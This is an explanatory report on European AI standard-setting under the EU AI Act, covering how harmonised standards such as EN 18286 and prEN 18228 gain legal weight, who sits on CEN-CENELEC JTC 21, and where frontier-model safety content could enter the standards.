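# Taking part in European AI standard-setting: who is represented, and how to influence safety standards for frontier models

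## How European standards gain legal weight under the AI Act

European AI standard-setting is the writing of technical standards that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements, test methods or definitions for a product or process, such as the dimensions of a plug or how a laboratory should measure lead in food. Companies are normally free to ignore standards, including under the AI Act. But EU law gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain standards, so firms, trade unions, consumer groups and regulators all send people to argue over the wording.

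Since the 1980s, EU product laws have stated the results legislators want, and technical experts have written standards that set out methods for achieving them. *Standard Setting*, an online guide (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025), describes this as a division of labour. Legislators also expect the experts to revise the standards when the state of the art changes, so that the law doesn't have to change.

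### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

Risk management is an example of how standards can add detail to the AI Act's requirements. Article 9 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must identify the hazards and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Article 8 also requires the provider to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Neither article specifies who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or how. Pouget and colleagues say a standard could specify the expertise needed to make the judgement, when to consult stakeholders, techniques for estimating the remaining risk, and checklists of hazards that any competent practitioner should know.

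Article 40 obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask for standards that cover these requirements. The Commission does this through a standardisation request, a formal decision addressed to the European standardisation organisations. It has asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management. The original request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, which a revised request moved to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A missed deadline has no automatic consequence, and the request stays in effect.

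The organisations then write the standard. The draft for Article 9 is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* ("pr" marks a draft). It sets out a process for identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them, and monitoring whether the controls work. The process covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, as StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* explains. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels, according to the scope statement in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

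Pouget and colleagues had expected this. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience with the products. AI systems are too varied and too new for a comparable limit, so the standard leaves the judgement to the provider and governs how the provider makes it.

National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft before CEN and CENELEC publish it. For prEN 18228, the Finnish body SFS (2026) took comments from 10 May to 9 July 2026. DIN, its German counterpart, held a public enquiry on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November.

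A published standard gains legal effect under the Act only once the European Commission cites it, which means publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first assesses whether the text meets the request and accurately reflects the law. According to the Commission, an annex to the standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements. Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities and courts presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

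Only one standard, EN 18286, has completed all these steps. It corresponds to Article 17 of the Act and sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities a provider uses to control its development work. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as the first harmonised standard for the Act, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. But providers gained the presumption only on 14 October, when the standard took effect after citation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes the benefit as a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Providers that follow EN 18286 will have no similar presumption for Article 9 until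 the Commission cites a standard on risk management.

### The bodies that write the standards

EU law recognises three European standardisation organisations, all independent of the EU institutions. CEN covers most products and services, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and SFS in Finland. The internal rules cited on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) require every member to give a final European standard the status of a national standard.

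National standards bodies are also the usual route into European standard-setting. Each one can run a mirror committee, where companies, public authorities, researchers and civil-society groups from that country decide its comments and votes. The committee can also appoint experts to draft standards at European level. A code of conduct requires these experts to work for the net benefit of the European community, even if their employer would prefer otherwise.

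The AI standards come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, Joint Technical Committee 21 or JTC 21, which the two organisations set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. The drafting happens in working groups, of which JTC 21 has five:

- WG 1 advises on strategy. It also created a task group on inclusiveness, which tries to bring new stakeholders into the discussions, according to CEN-CENELEC.
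- WG 2 covers operational aspects and is drafting the risk management standard.
- WG 3 covers engineering aspects.
- WG 4 covers foundational and societal aspects. Its projects include a standard on logging, which appears in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.
- WG 5 covers cybersecurity.

Commission officials attend plenary, working group and task group meetings as observers and counsellors. They do not draft standards, but they can warn early if a text departs from the Act. The Commission also decided to assess for itself whether standards for the AI Act are fit for citation, although for many other EU laws it hires outside consultants to do this.

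Four European organisations can comment and participate in standard-setting without first joining a national committee. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms, ANEC consumers, ECOS the environment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) workers. All four receive EU funding. People in the field call them the Annex III organisations, after an annex to Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. The AI Act's own Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, is unrelated. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

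JTC 21 has an international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. European committees prefer to adopt international standards, partly because World Trade Organization rules discourage countries from using standards to block trade. An agreement between CEN and ISO allows them to adopt an international text in full. They make an exception when an international text does not fit the law. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, has different goals and definitions from the quality management system in Article 17, so the European Commission asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

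The amended Article 40 also requires participants in standard-setting to seek to promote investment, innovation and the competitiveness of the EU market (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). They must also seek balanced representation of interests and take into account international standards consistent with EU values and fundamental rights. A company that wants a less demanding standard and a consumer group that wants a stricter one can both find support in these aims.

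### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU safety legislation listed in Annex I covers the product and requires a third party to check it. Robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* groups these uses into eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system.

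General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under a different part of the Act, Chapter V. They can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Article 53 requires all providers of these models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

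Article 51 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the category closest to what researchers call frontier models. Under the text adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to belong to this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

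Both sets of duties can apply to the same piece of software. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the firm must manage the tool's risks under Article 9, and the model's developer must manage systemic risks under Article 55. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most high-risk systems.

Under Article 40, standards can give a presumption of conformity with the duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V as well as with the high-risk requirements. But the European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had issued no request for standards on general-purpose models. Providers of these models rely instead on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission presents as a comparable compliance tool. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known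 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The requested standards that JTC 21 is working on concern high-risk systems, so anyone who joins to work on frontier models will find no requested standard for them.

### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

A provider may ignore the harmonised standards and work out for itself what Article 9 requires, using legal opinions, textbooks or industry guides. Pouget and colleagues point out that such material may be available sooner or fit a particular product better. But the provider then loses the presumption of conformity. It has to persuade an authority that its own reading of "acceptable" was right, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover at stake, so most compliance departments would presumably rather rely on a cited standard.

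For some products, whether an outside body has to inspect the system also depends on standards. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can keep that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are missing. EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, corresponds to Article 17, so applying it is not enough to keep the self-assessment option. Article 43 applies a similar condition to biometric systems.

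The amending law also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law for their own sector. It lets machinery makers use standards cited under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the EU's machinery regulation, until the EU cites AI standards under that regulation.

A cited standard is still not binding, and the presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers. If the drafters leave out a contested subject to reach agreement, companies that follow the standard get no presumption on that subject, and the text of the Act still applies.

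### The current timetable

Late standards have already changed the law. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, and its recitals give the delay in standards as one reason, alongside delays in setting up national authorities. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the practices prohibited in the original Act |
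| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the AI Office can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

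The AI Office has begun enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 29 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned model safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

High-risk systems already on the market before the Act's requirements for them start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Digital Omnibus moved most AI requirements for machines into the machinery regulation, where they are to apply by August 2028.

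Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates apply whether or not standards have been published, and warns companies not to count on another extension. The drafters therefore have little time. iTeh Standards lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the first part of the logging standard. The Commission took roughly three months to cite EN 18286 after its publication. At that pace, it would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. Pouget and colleagues thought providers should ideally have about a year to prepare.

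## Who sits on the AI standards committee

No public list shows who works on JTC 21 or who employs them. Registered experts can look up the members on an online platform, but the only affiliation it lists is the national standards body that appointed each person. The European Commission explained this in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Public access to the committee's composition was still an open issue in the Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

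There are no official figures, and the two counts people rely on appear to contradict each other. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, put companies and consultancies at 55% of participants. JTC 21 surveyed its own participants that spring, and the Commission reads the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half.

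### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory built its list of 143 people mainly from LinkedIn. Its researchers searched for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as participants and a few whom they found through conference profiles and similar pages. Of the people listed, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 academia and think tanks (16%), and 13 civil society (9%). The remaining 29 fall outside these groups, and some presumably work for public authorities or standards bodies.

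More than half of the company representatives came from European firms in sectors as different as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity, and most of these firms had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter came from US companies, which more often had several people on it. The researchers found four current employees from Microsoft, four from IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

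The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership, though several sources told it the list seemed accurate. It sees no reason to assume a bias in who mentions JTC 21 online. This seems too confident, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have more commercial reason than civil servants to advertise their seat on the committee.

The committee's own survey began on 14 March 2025. The Inclusiveness task group asked participants about their country, gender, experience in standardisation and time commitments, the interest they represented, and how well they knew the AI Act and fundamental rights. Of the 195 people eligible, 146 (75%) responded. This response rate is high, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) warns that nobody can fully guarantee that the sample is representative. JTC 21 has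 put a summary on its website and the results on the experts' platform.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gives one combined figure, "more than half", for civil society, public authorities, academics and independents. It does not break this down by group, so the majority could depend heavily on the independents. Observers could also answer the survey. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers and counsellors, and any who responded would presumably have counted as public authorities.

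The European Commission had earlier taken the opposite view, acknowledging in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025) that industry still represented the majority of participants. It said that there were more than 200 registered experts and that it had no official figures on whom they represented. The survey started only two months later, so a change in membership is unlikely to explain the difference.

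### How both counts can be right

Much depends on how one classes consultants. If only the 54 company representatives in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample count as industry, its share falls from 55% to 38%. In fact, it would take only seven of the 24 consultants to turn the result around. With those seven classed as independents, 72 of the 143 people would be outside industry, a bare majority. (This assumes that the 29 people outside the four groups do not represent industry either.)

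This kind of reclassification is likely when a survey asks people which interest they represent. A self-employed consultant could in good faith describe herself as independent, even if her largest client is a technology company. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, but the group documents no specific case. Counting every consultant as industry is also a guess, because some may advise public bodies or small firms, and an EU-funded programme run by StandICT.eu pays for some experts to take part.

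Small firms are also hard to classify. Their representative, SBS, speaks for businesses that will have to comply with the standards, but EU law gives it a similar status to the organisations that represent consumers and workers. Its experts could count as industry or as a counterweight to industry, depending on the question.

The 49 eligible people who did not respond to the survey add further uncertainty. Suppose that 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, were outside industry. The share outside industry among all 195 people could then be anywhere from 38% (74/195), if all 49 nonrespondents were from industry, to 63% (123/195), if none were. To guarantee a majority of the 195, at least 98 respondents (67%) would have to be outside industry.

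The same calculation works for the LinkedIn count, in which 65 of the 143 people were outside companies and consultancies. If the committee had 200 members at the time, 57 were missing from the list, and the true share outside industry was between 33% and 61%. The two ranges mostly overlap, even before considering whether consultants should count as industry.

Companies were probably the largest group in early 2025. Neither count shows whether companies and the consultants they pay formed a majority. Civil society was a small minority in the only count that lists it separately.

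### Attendance and active drafting

The committee's plenary meetings, where national delegations discuss strategy, have grown. ETUC reported that more than 100 people followed the February 2024 plenary in person or online, and that over 160 took part in the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen.

According to ETUC, the civil-society groups in Copenhagen were ANEC, ETUC, SBS and several non-profits, including Equinet (a network of national equality bodies), the 5Rights Foundation (which works on children's rights online) and ForHumanity. Other civil-society participants, such as representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, came in their national delegations.

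Far fewer people write the standards than sit on the committee. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write standards. This is one person's estimate for one country, but the workload makes it plausible. According to ETUC, the committee draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and the draft on quality management more than 1,100. The working group on risk management then had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had dealt with comments.

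An organisation with few staff cannot follow all of this. In CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a slide deck, ETUC reports the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standardisation and about 14 to 17 experts active in technical committees. They cover all of ETUC's standards work, from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. ETUC joins a committee only if the project directly affects workers, it has a suitable expert, and it has the resources to take part for several years.

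In October 2025 the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, concentrated the drafting further by asking JTC 21 to form small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. According to ETUC, some experts objected to the board's decisions, and the chair of JTC 21 prepared an implementation plan that took account of their concerns. Small groups can work faster, but limiting them to already active experts favours people who had the time and money to be active.

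### Convenors, project leaders and editors

A few posts carry more influence than an ordinary seat. A convenor runs a working group and judges when it has reached consensus. A project leader manages the work on one standard, and an editor writes the text and proposes how to respond to comments. During the public enquiry on the quality management standard, for example, national bodies and others sent 1,288 comments. The editor's proposed resolutions were the default, so anyone who disagreed had to request reconsideration, with a five-day meeting in London to examine the requests.

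Industry does not hold all of these posts. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman:

- SBS holds the convenorship of WG 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ETUC leads the Inclusiveness task group, and ANEC provides a co-chair.
- ANEC also has experts in all the working groups.
- ECOS seems to monitor the work without taking an active part in technical discussions.

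The convenorship of WG 2 is the most important of these for the content of standards. The Inclusiveness task group has less direct influence because it does not draft standards. SBS and ETUC proposed it, and JTC 21 created it in January 2023. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC chaired it alone until 2025, when, according to ETUC, Cezara Popovici of ANEC became co-chair. SBS, some civil-society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission take part in its monthly meetings.

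The task group helps produce the newsletter that ETUC publishes. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) reported more than 100 subscribers in July 2024, and the newsletter had about 500 by the time the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. In April 2025, the task group and the AI Standards Hub held an invitation-only workshop where the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure to civil-society organisations. After the survey, the task group proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive.

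Companies are well represented among the editors, especially where a European text builds on an international one. By early 2025, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards, according to the committee's published progress overview. Corporate Europe Observatory found editors' names for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of the editors were corporate representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

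Civil society has less access to the international committee, SC 42, than to JTC 21. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO's work. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 at the time of the investigation, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA were among its convenors. People active in both committees described SC 42 as much less diverse than JTC 21. Published figures on ISO's participants are old, but a 2004 study of ISO standards found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%.

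The dispute over quality management shows that these posts carry influence, but also that this influence has limits. The JTC 21 editor for quality management was a Microsoft employee who had also edited the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the international text. The Commission and some other experts thought it fitted the AI Act poorly. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line when drafting EN 18286 and depart from it where necessary. The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the argument delayed the start of work by more than a year.

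Editors and convenors must also be willing to do a lot of work. In 2023 the committee's leaders were looking for people who could write and people who could build consensus, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*. Someone who has the time may find these posts easier to get than their influence suggests.

### National delegations

Mirror committees decide how the national standards bodies vote, so their membership matters at least as much as JTC 21's. According to a report for the European Commission's High-Level Forum on standardisation, broad involvement at this level is vital if the national position is to reflect diverse interests.

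A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three of them:

| National committee | Listed members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

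These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from published lists. But they cover only three of the 34 countries whose standards bodies belong to CEN and CENELEC, and they include members who rarely take part.

A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. The French committee has several participants each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM, and all four companies also sit on the British one, along with Google and Meta. A small German firm would normally have access only to DIN, the German national body. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says that if he were Google, he would send his best people to Germany and France and have colleagues repeat their arguments elsewhere.

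Several participants described meetings where colleagues from one company represented different countries. One recalled people from seven countries supporting very similar opinions, who turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described an expert from one country defending a comment by a colleague at the same company who represented another country. Their accounts agree, but outsiders cannot check them without minutes or lists of affiliations, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

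Microsoft employees also regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft and the Irish standards body co-hosted the February 2024 plenary at the company's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. The Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath.

The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee has agreed, but they leave some discretion. One expert explained that a delegate can support a position half-heartedly, or abstain in a way that leads others to object. Heads of delegation also tend to have time to prepare, which gives their opinion weight when the national committee forms its position.

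A company on a national committee has no vote of its own and has to persuade the other members. If only about twenty of them follow the work, though, one well-prepared person can make a difference, whether they represent a consumer group or Microsoft. ANEC has therefore set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and is preparing them to join their national mirror committees. But ETUC says it does not have the 34 experts it would need to cover every national body.

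Companies can join ETSI directly, unlike CEN and CENELEC. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The national delegations in CEN and CENELEC make direct entry harder for foreign companies, but those with European branches can still get in. ETSI does its own work on AI, including baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, and WG 5 of JTC 21 coordinates with it.

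### The dispute over industry's role

The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes deep technical expertise and knowledge of the industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so they have good reason to help write them. The Commission rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

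The delays give this argument some force. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials blamed them largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Turning away engineers whom companies pay to attend would make that shortage worse.

Critics reply that companies bring their interests as well as their expertise. Shrishak points out that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper compliance is for the company. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the investigation, said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Small firms also use the standards and may gain little from texts that suit companies operating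 in many jurisdictions.

The main objection to industry's weight is that the standards now cover fundamental rights. Harmonised standards used to deal with product safety, such as the flammability of toys, but the AI Act lets companies use them to show that they respect fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepts that standards are useful for technical details, but does not think private organisations should make decisions about fundamental rights. A job applicant rejected by an AI system has an interest in how the standard treats bias, but will probably never hear of the committee that wrote it.

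In response, the Commission says it assesses standards before they are cited, and that member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. It also says far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part in JTC 21 than in standard-setting for other product safety laws. Civil-society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. Dornier was more cautious and wanted to wait for the votes.

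The definition of risk is the clearest case of a minority view prevailing. ISO/IEC standards treat risk as risk to the organisation, which would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profit and opportunities. According to an expert who sits on both committees, nobody in SC 42 had challenged this definition until it came up in JTC 21. The Commission agreed that it did not fit the AI Act, and the draft standard on risk management now covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

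The critics in that case could cite the text of the Act, and the Commission supported them. They would have less support on a question the Act leaves open, such as how much testing a provider must do before it may call a risk acceptable. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. The outcome on such questions depends much more on who drafts the standard and who votes on it.

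## Where frontier-model safety can enter the standards

A safety-focused participant is someone who joins standards work mainly to reduce severe risks from frontier models, whoever employs them. They first have to pick a project. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists the major JTC 21 projects as of July 2026, and none of them is about frontier models. The European drafts that could gain legal effect concern high-risk systems. The projects that deal directly with advanced models are international or American and so far have no legal effect under the AI Act.

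### What the 2025 request covers

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871, is the European Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC. Its title limits it to standards "as regards high-risk AI-systems". The Commission asks for technical specifications of Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which all concern such systems, and tells the drafters to take account of Chapters I, IV and IX in particular. Chapter V, which contains the duties for general-purpose models, is not on that list, and these models do not appear anywhere in the decision.

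A frontier model can still come under the standards as a component of a high-risk system. A company that builds an exam-scoring tool on a frontier model has to test the tool and control its risks, and it may need information that only the model's developer has. If a standard required evidence about the underlying model, the developer's customers would press it for that evidence. This works only for high-risk uses, and a chatbot does not count as a high-risk system just because it could help someone design a pathogen.

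The request also restricts which methods the drafters can require. Standards must reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as what people in the field accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. Red-teaming, in which testers attack or provoke a system to find its failures, probably meets this definition because developers already use it widely, but a new technique for detecting deception inside a model probably doesn't.

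Drafters can go beyond the legal requirements, but each standard must separate the clauses needed for compliance from the rest. A clause on frontier risks would not give companies a presumption of conformity if it didn't correspond to anything in the requested articles.

The request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication date for the logging standard, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace the request. A replacement could add general-purpose models, but when the Commission replaced its 2023 request, it deliberately kept the scope the same. It consulted the European standardisation organisations, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Anyone who wants a wider scope should start with these bodies, ideally before the Commission circulates a draft.

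### The Code of Practice as a substitute

Providers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. All providers of general-purpose models can use its chapters on transparency and copyright. The chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

Even when the Code and a cited standard recommend the same measures, only the standard shifts the burden of proof to the AI Office in a dispute. Suppose the Office thinks a developer's tests of whether its model can help with cyberattacks were too weak. If the developer had followed a cited standard for these tests, the Office would have to prove that the developer had breached the Act. Article 55 also allows a developer to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but according to Mondaq,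 following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 covered independent external evaluations, protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

The Commission has also begun to publish detailed guidance on the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who manages systemic risk inside a company. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report compares these duties with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed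 checklist for allocating the responsibilities. A future standard could reuse much of this material.

### When standards for general-purpose models might arrive

In November 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission was postponing standards for general-purpose models so that it could test the Code first. In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, and that technical advances and changes to the regulations could make the standards less relevant.

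The postponement still appears to hold as of December 2026. The European Parliament had recorded no request by October, and there has been no sign of one since.

The 2030 date also remains plausible, although it was a journalist's estimate and the Commission has not committed to it. The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, and the first presumption of conformity followed in October 2026, almost 41 months later. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a first cited standard around June 2030. Standards for general-purpose models could take less time because the Code already provides a structure and some agreed content, or more time because testing methods change quickly and the companies involved have a lot at stake.

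The Commission has proposed a reform of the standards system that might help. It would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. At that pace, a standard started in early 2027 would still not be ready until 2031. A more useful change for frontier models would let companies use interim outputs of standards work to help show conformity. The proposal would also allow wider use of outside specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree.

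### Risk management: prEN 18228

WG 2's draft on risk management is the broadest of the requested standards. It covers direct risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure if that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

The draft, in the edition of the Slovenian standards institute, has several places for frontier content:

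- **Foreseeable misuse.** The draft's definition includes intentional misuse and misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A participant could propose that providers consider what a capable model makes possible when someone connects it to tools or to other models.
- **System characteristics.** Providers must identify characteristics of the system that relate to risk. For systems built on a general-purpose model, these could include the model's known dangerous capabilities and how much it can do without supervision.
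- **Testing.** The draft has clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and reporting. A participant could ask providers to repeat their tests when the supplier updates the underlying model.
- **Management responsibilities.** The four responsibilities in Commitment 8 could be adapted for this clause.
- **Examples of hazards.** Annex A lists hazards and the harm they can lead to. The annex is informative, meaning that it contains guidance rather than requirements, so an addition there should meet less resistance but would also have less force.

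The difficulty is timing, because the public enquiries in Finland and Germany have already closed. Under exceptional rules from October 2025, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote. If it does, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. If a draft fails its enquiry, as the one on quality management did, the committee has to revise the current draft. A newcomer should therefore expect to work on the second edition, though they may still have some influence on the first.

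Portail Qualité also lists a planned technical report with a checklist for AI risk management, which may be an easier place to include frontier-model safety. The report did not yet have a number in July. Technical reports set no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. But providers who have to identify hazards will probably look for a list, and they can easily overlook a category missing from the checklist.

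### Accuracy and robustness: prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5

The number prEN 18229-2 used to refer to the accuracy and robustness standard, but by July 2026 it referred to one on transparency. In February, ETUC had reported that the working group's final version of the accuracy and robustness standard was about to go to the Commission before the public enquiry. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has the old title, but its abstract describes the new subject.

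Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5. WG 4 is responsible for both, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as their start date. Neither DIN entry lists a public draft, so these are the least advanced of the requested standards discussed here. WG 4 will presumably reuse the text from February, but a newcomer can still take part in drafting before the enquiry.

The scope of Part 4 includes terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI systems in any sector. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists three experts with fellowships connected to it: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai from France and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug from Germany. All three are convenors, so they would be natural people to contact. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* invites specialists to join WG 4 or WG 3. It describes the framework as a single standard,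 so it probably predates the split, but the committee probably still has work for specialists.

Robustness is the more relevant of the two for frontier safety. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness requirement has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand, both of which depend on the use case, the data and the model. The paper criticises the planned standards for trying to cover every system without this detail, and proposes a framework with several layers to add it.

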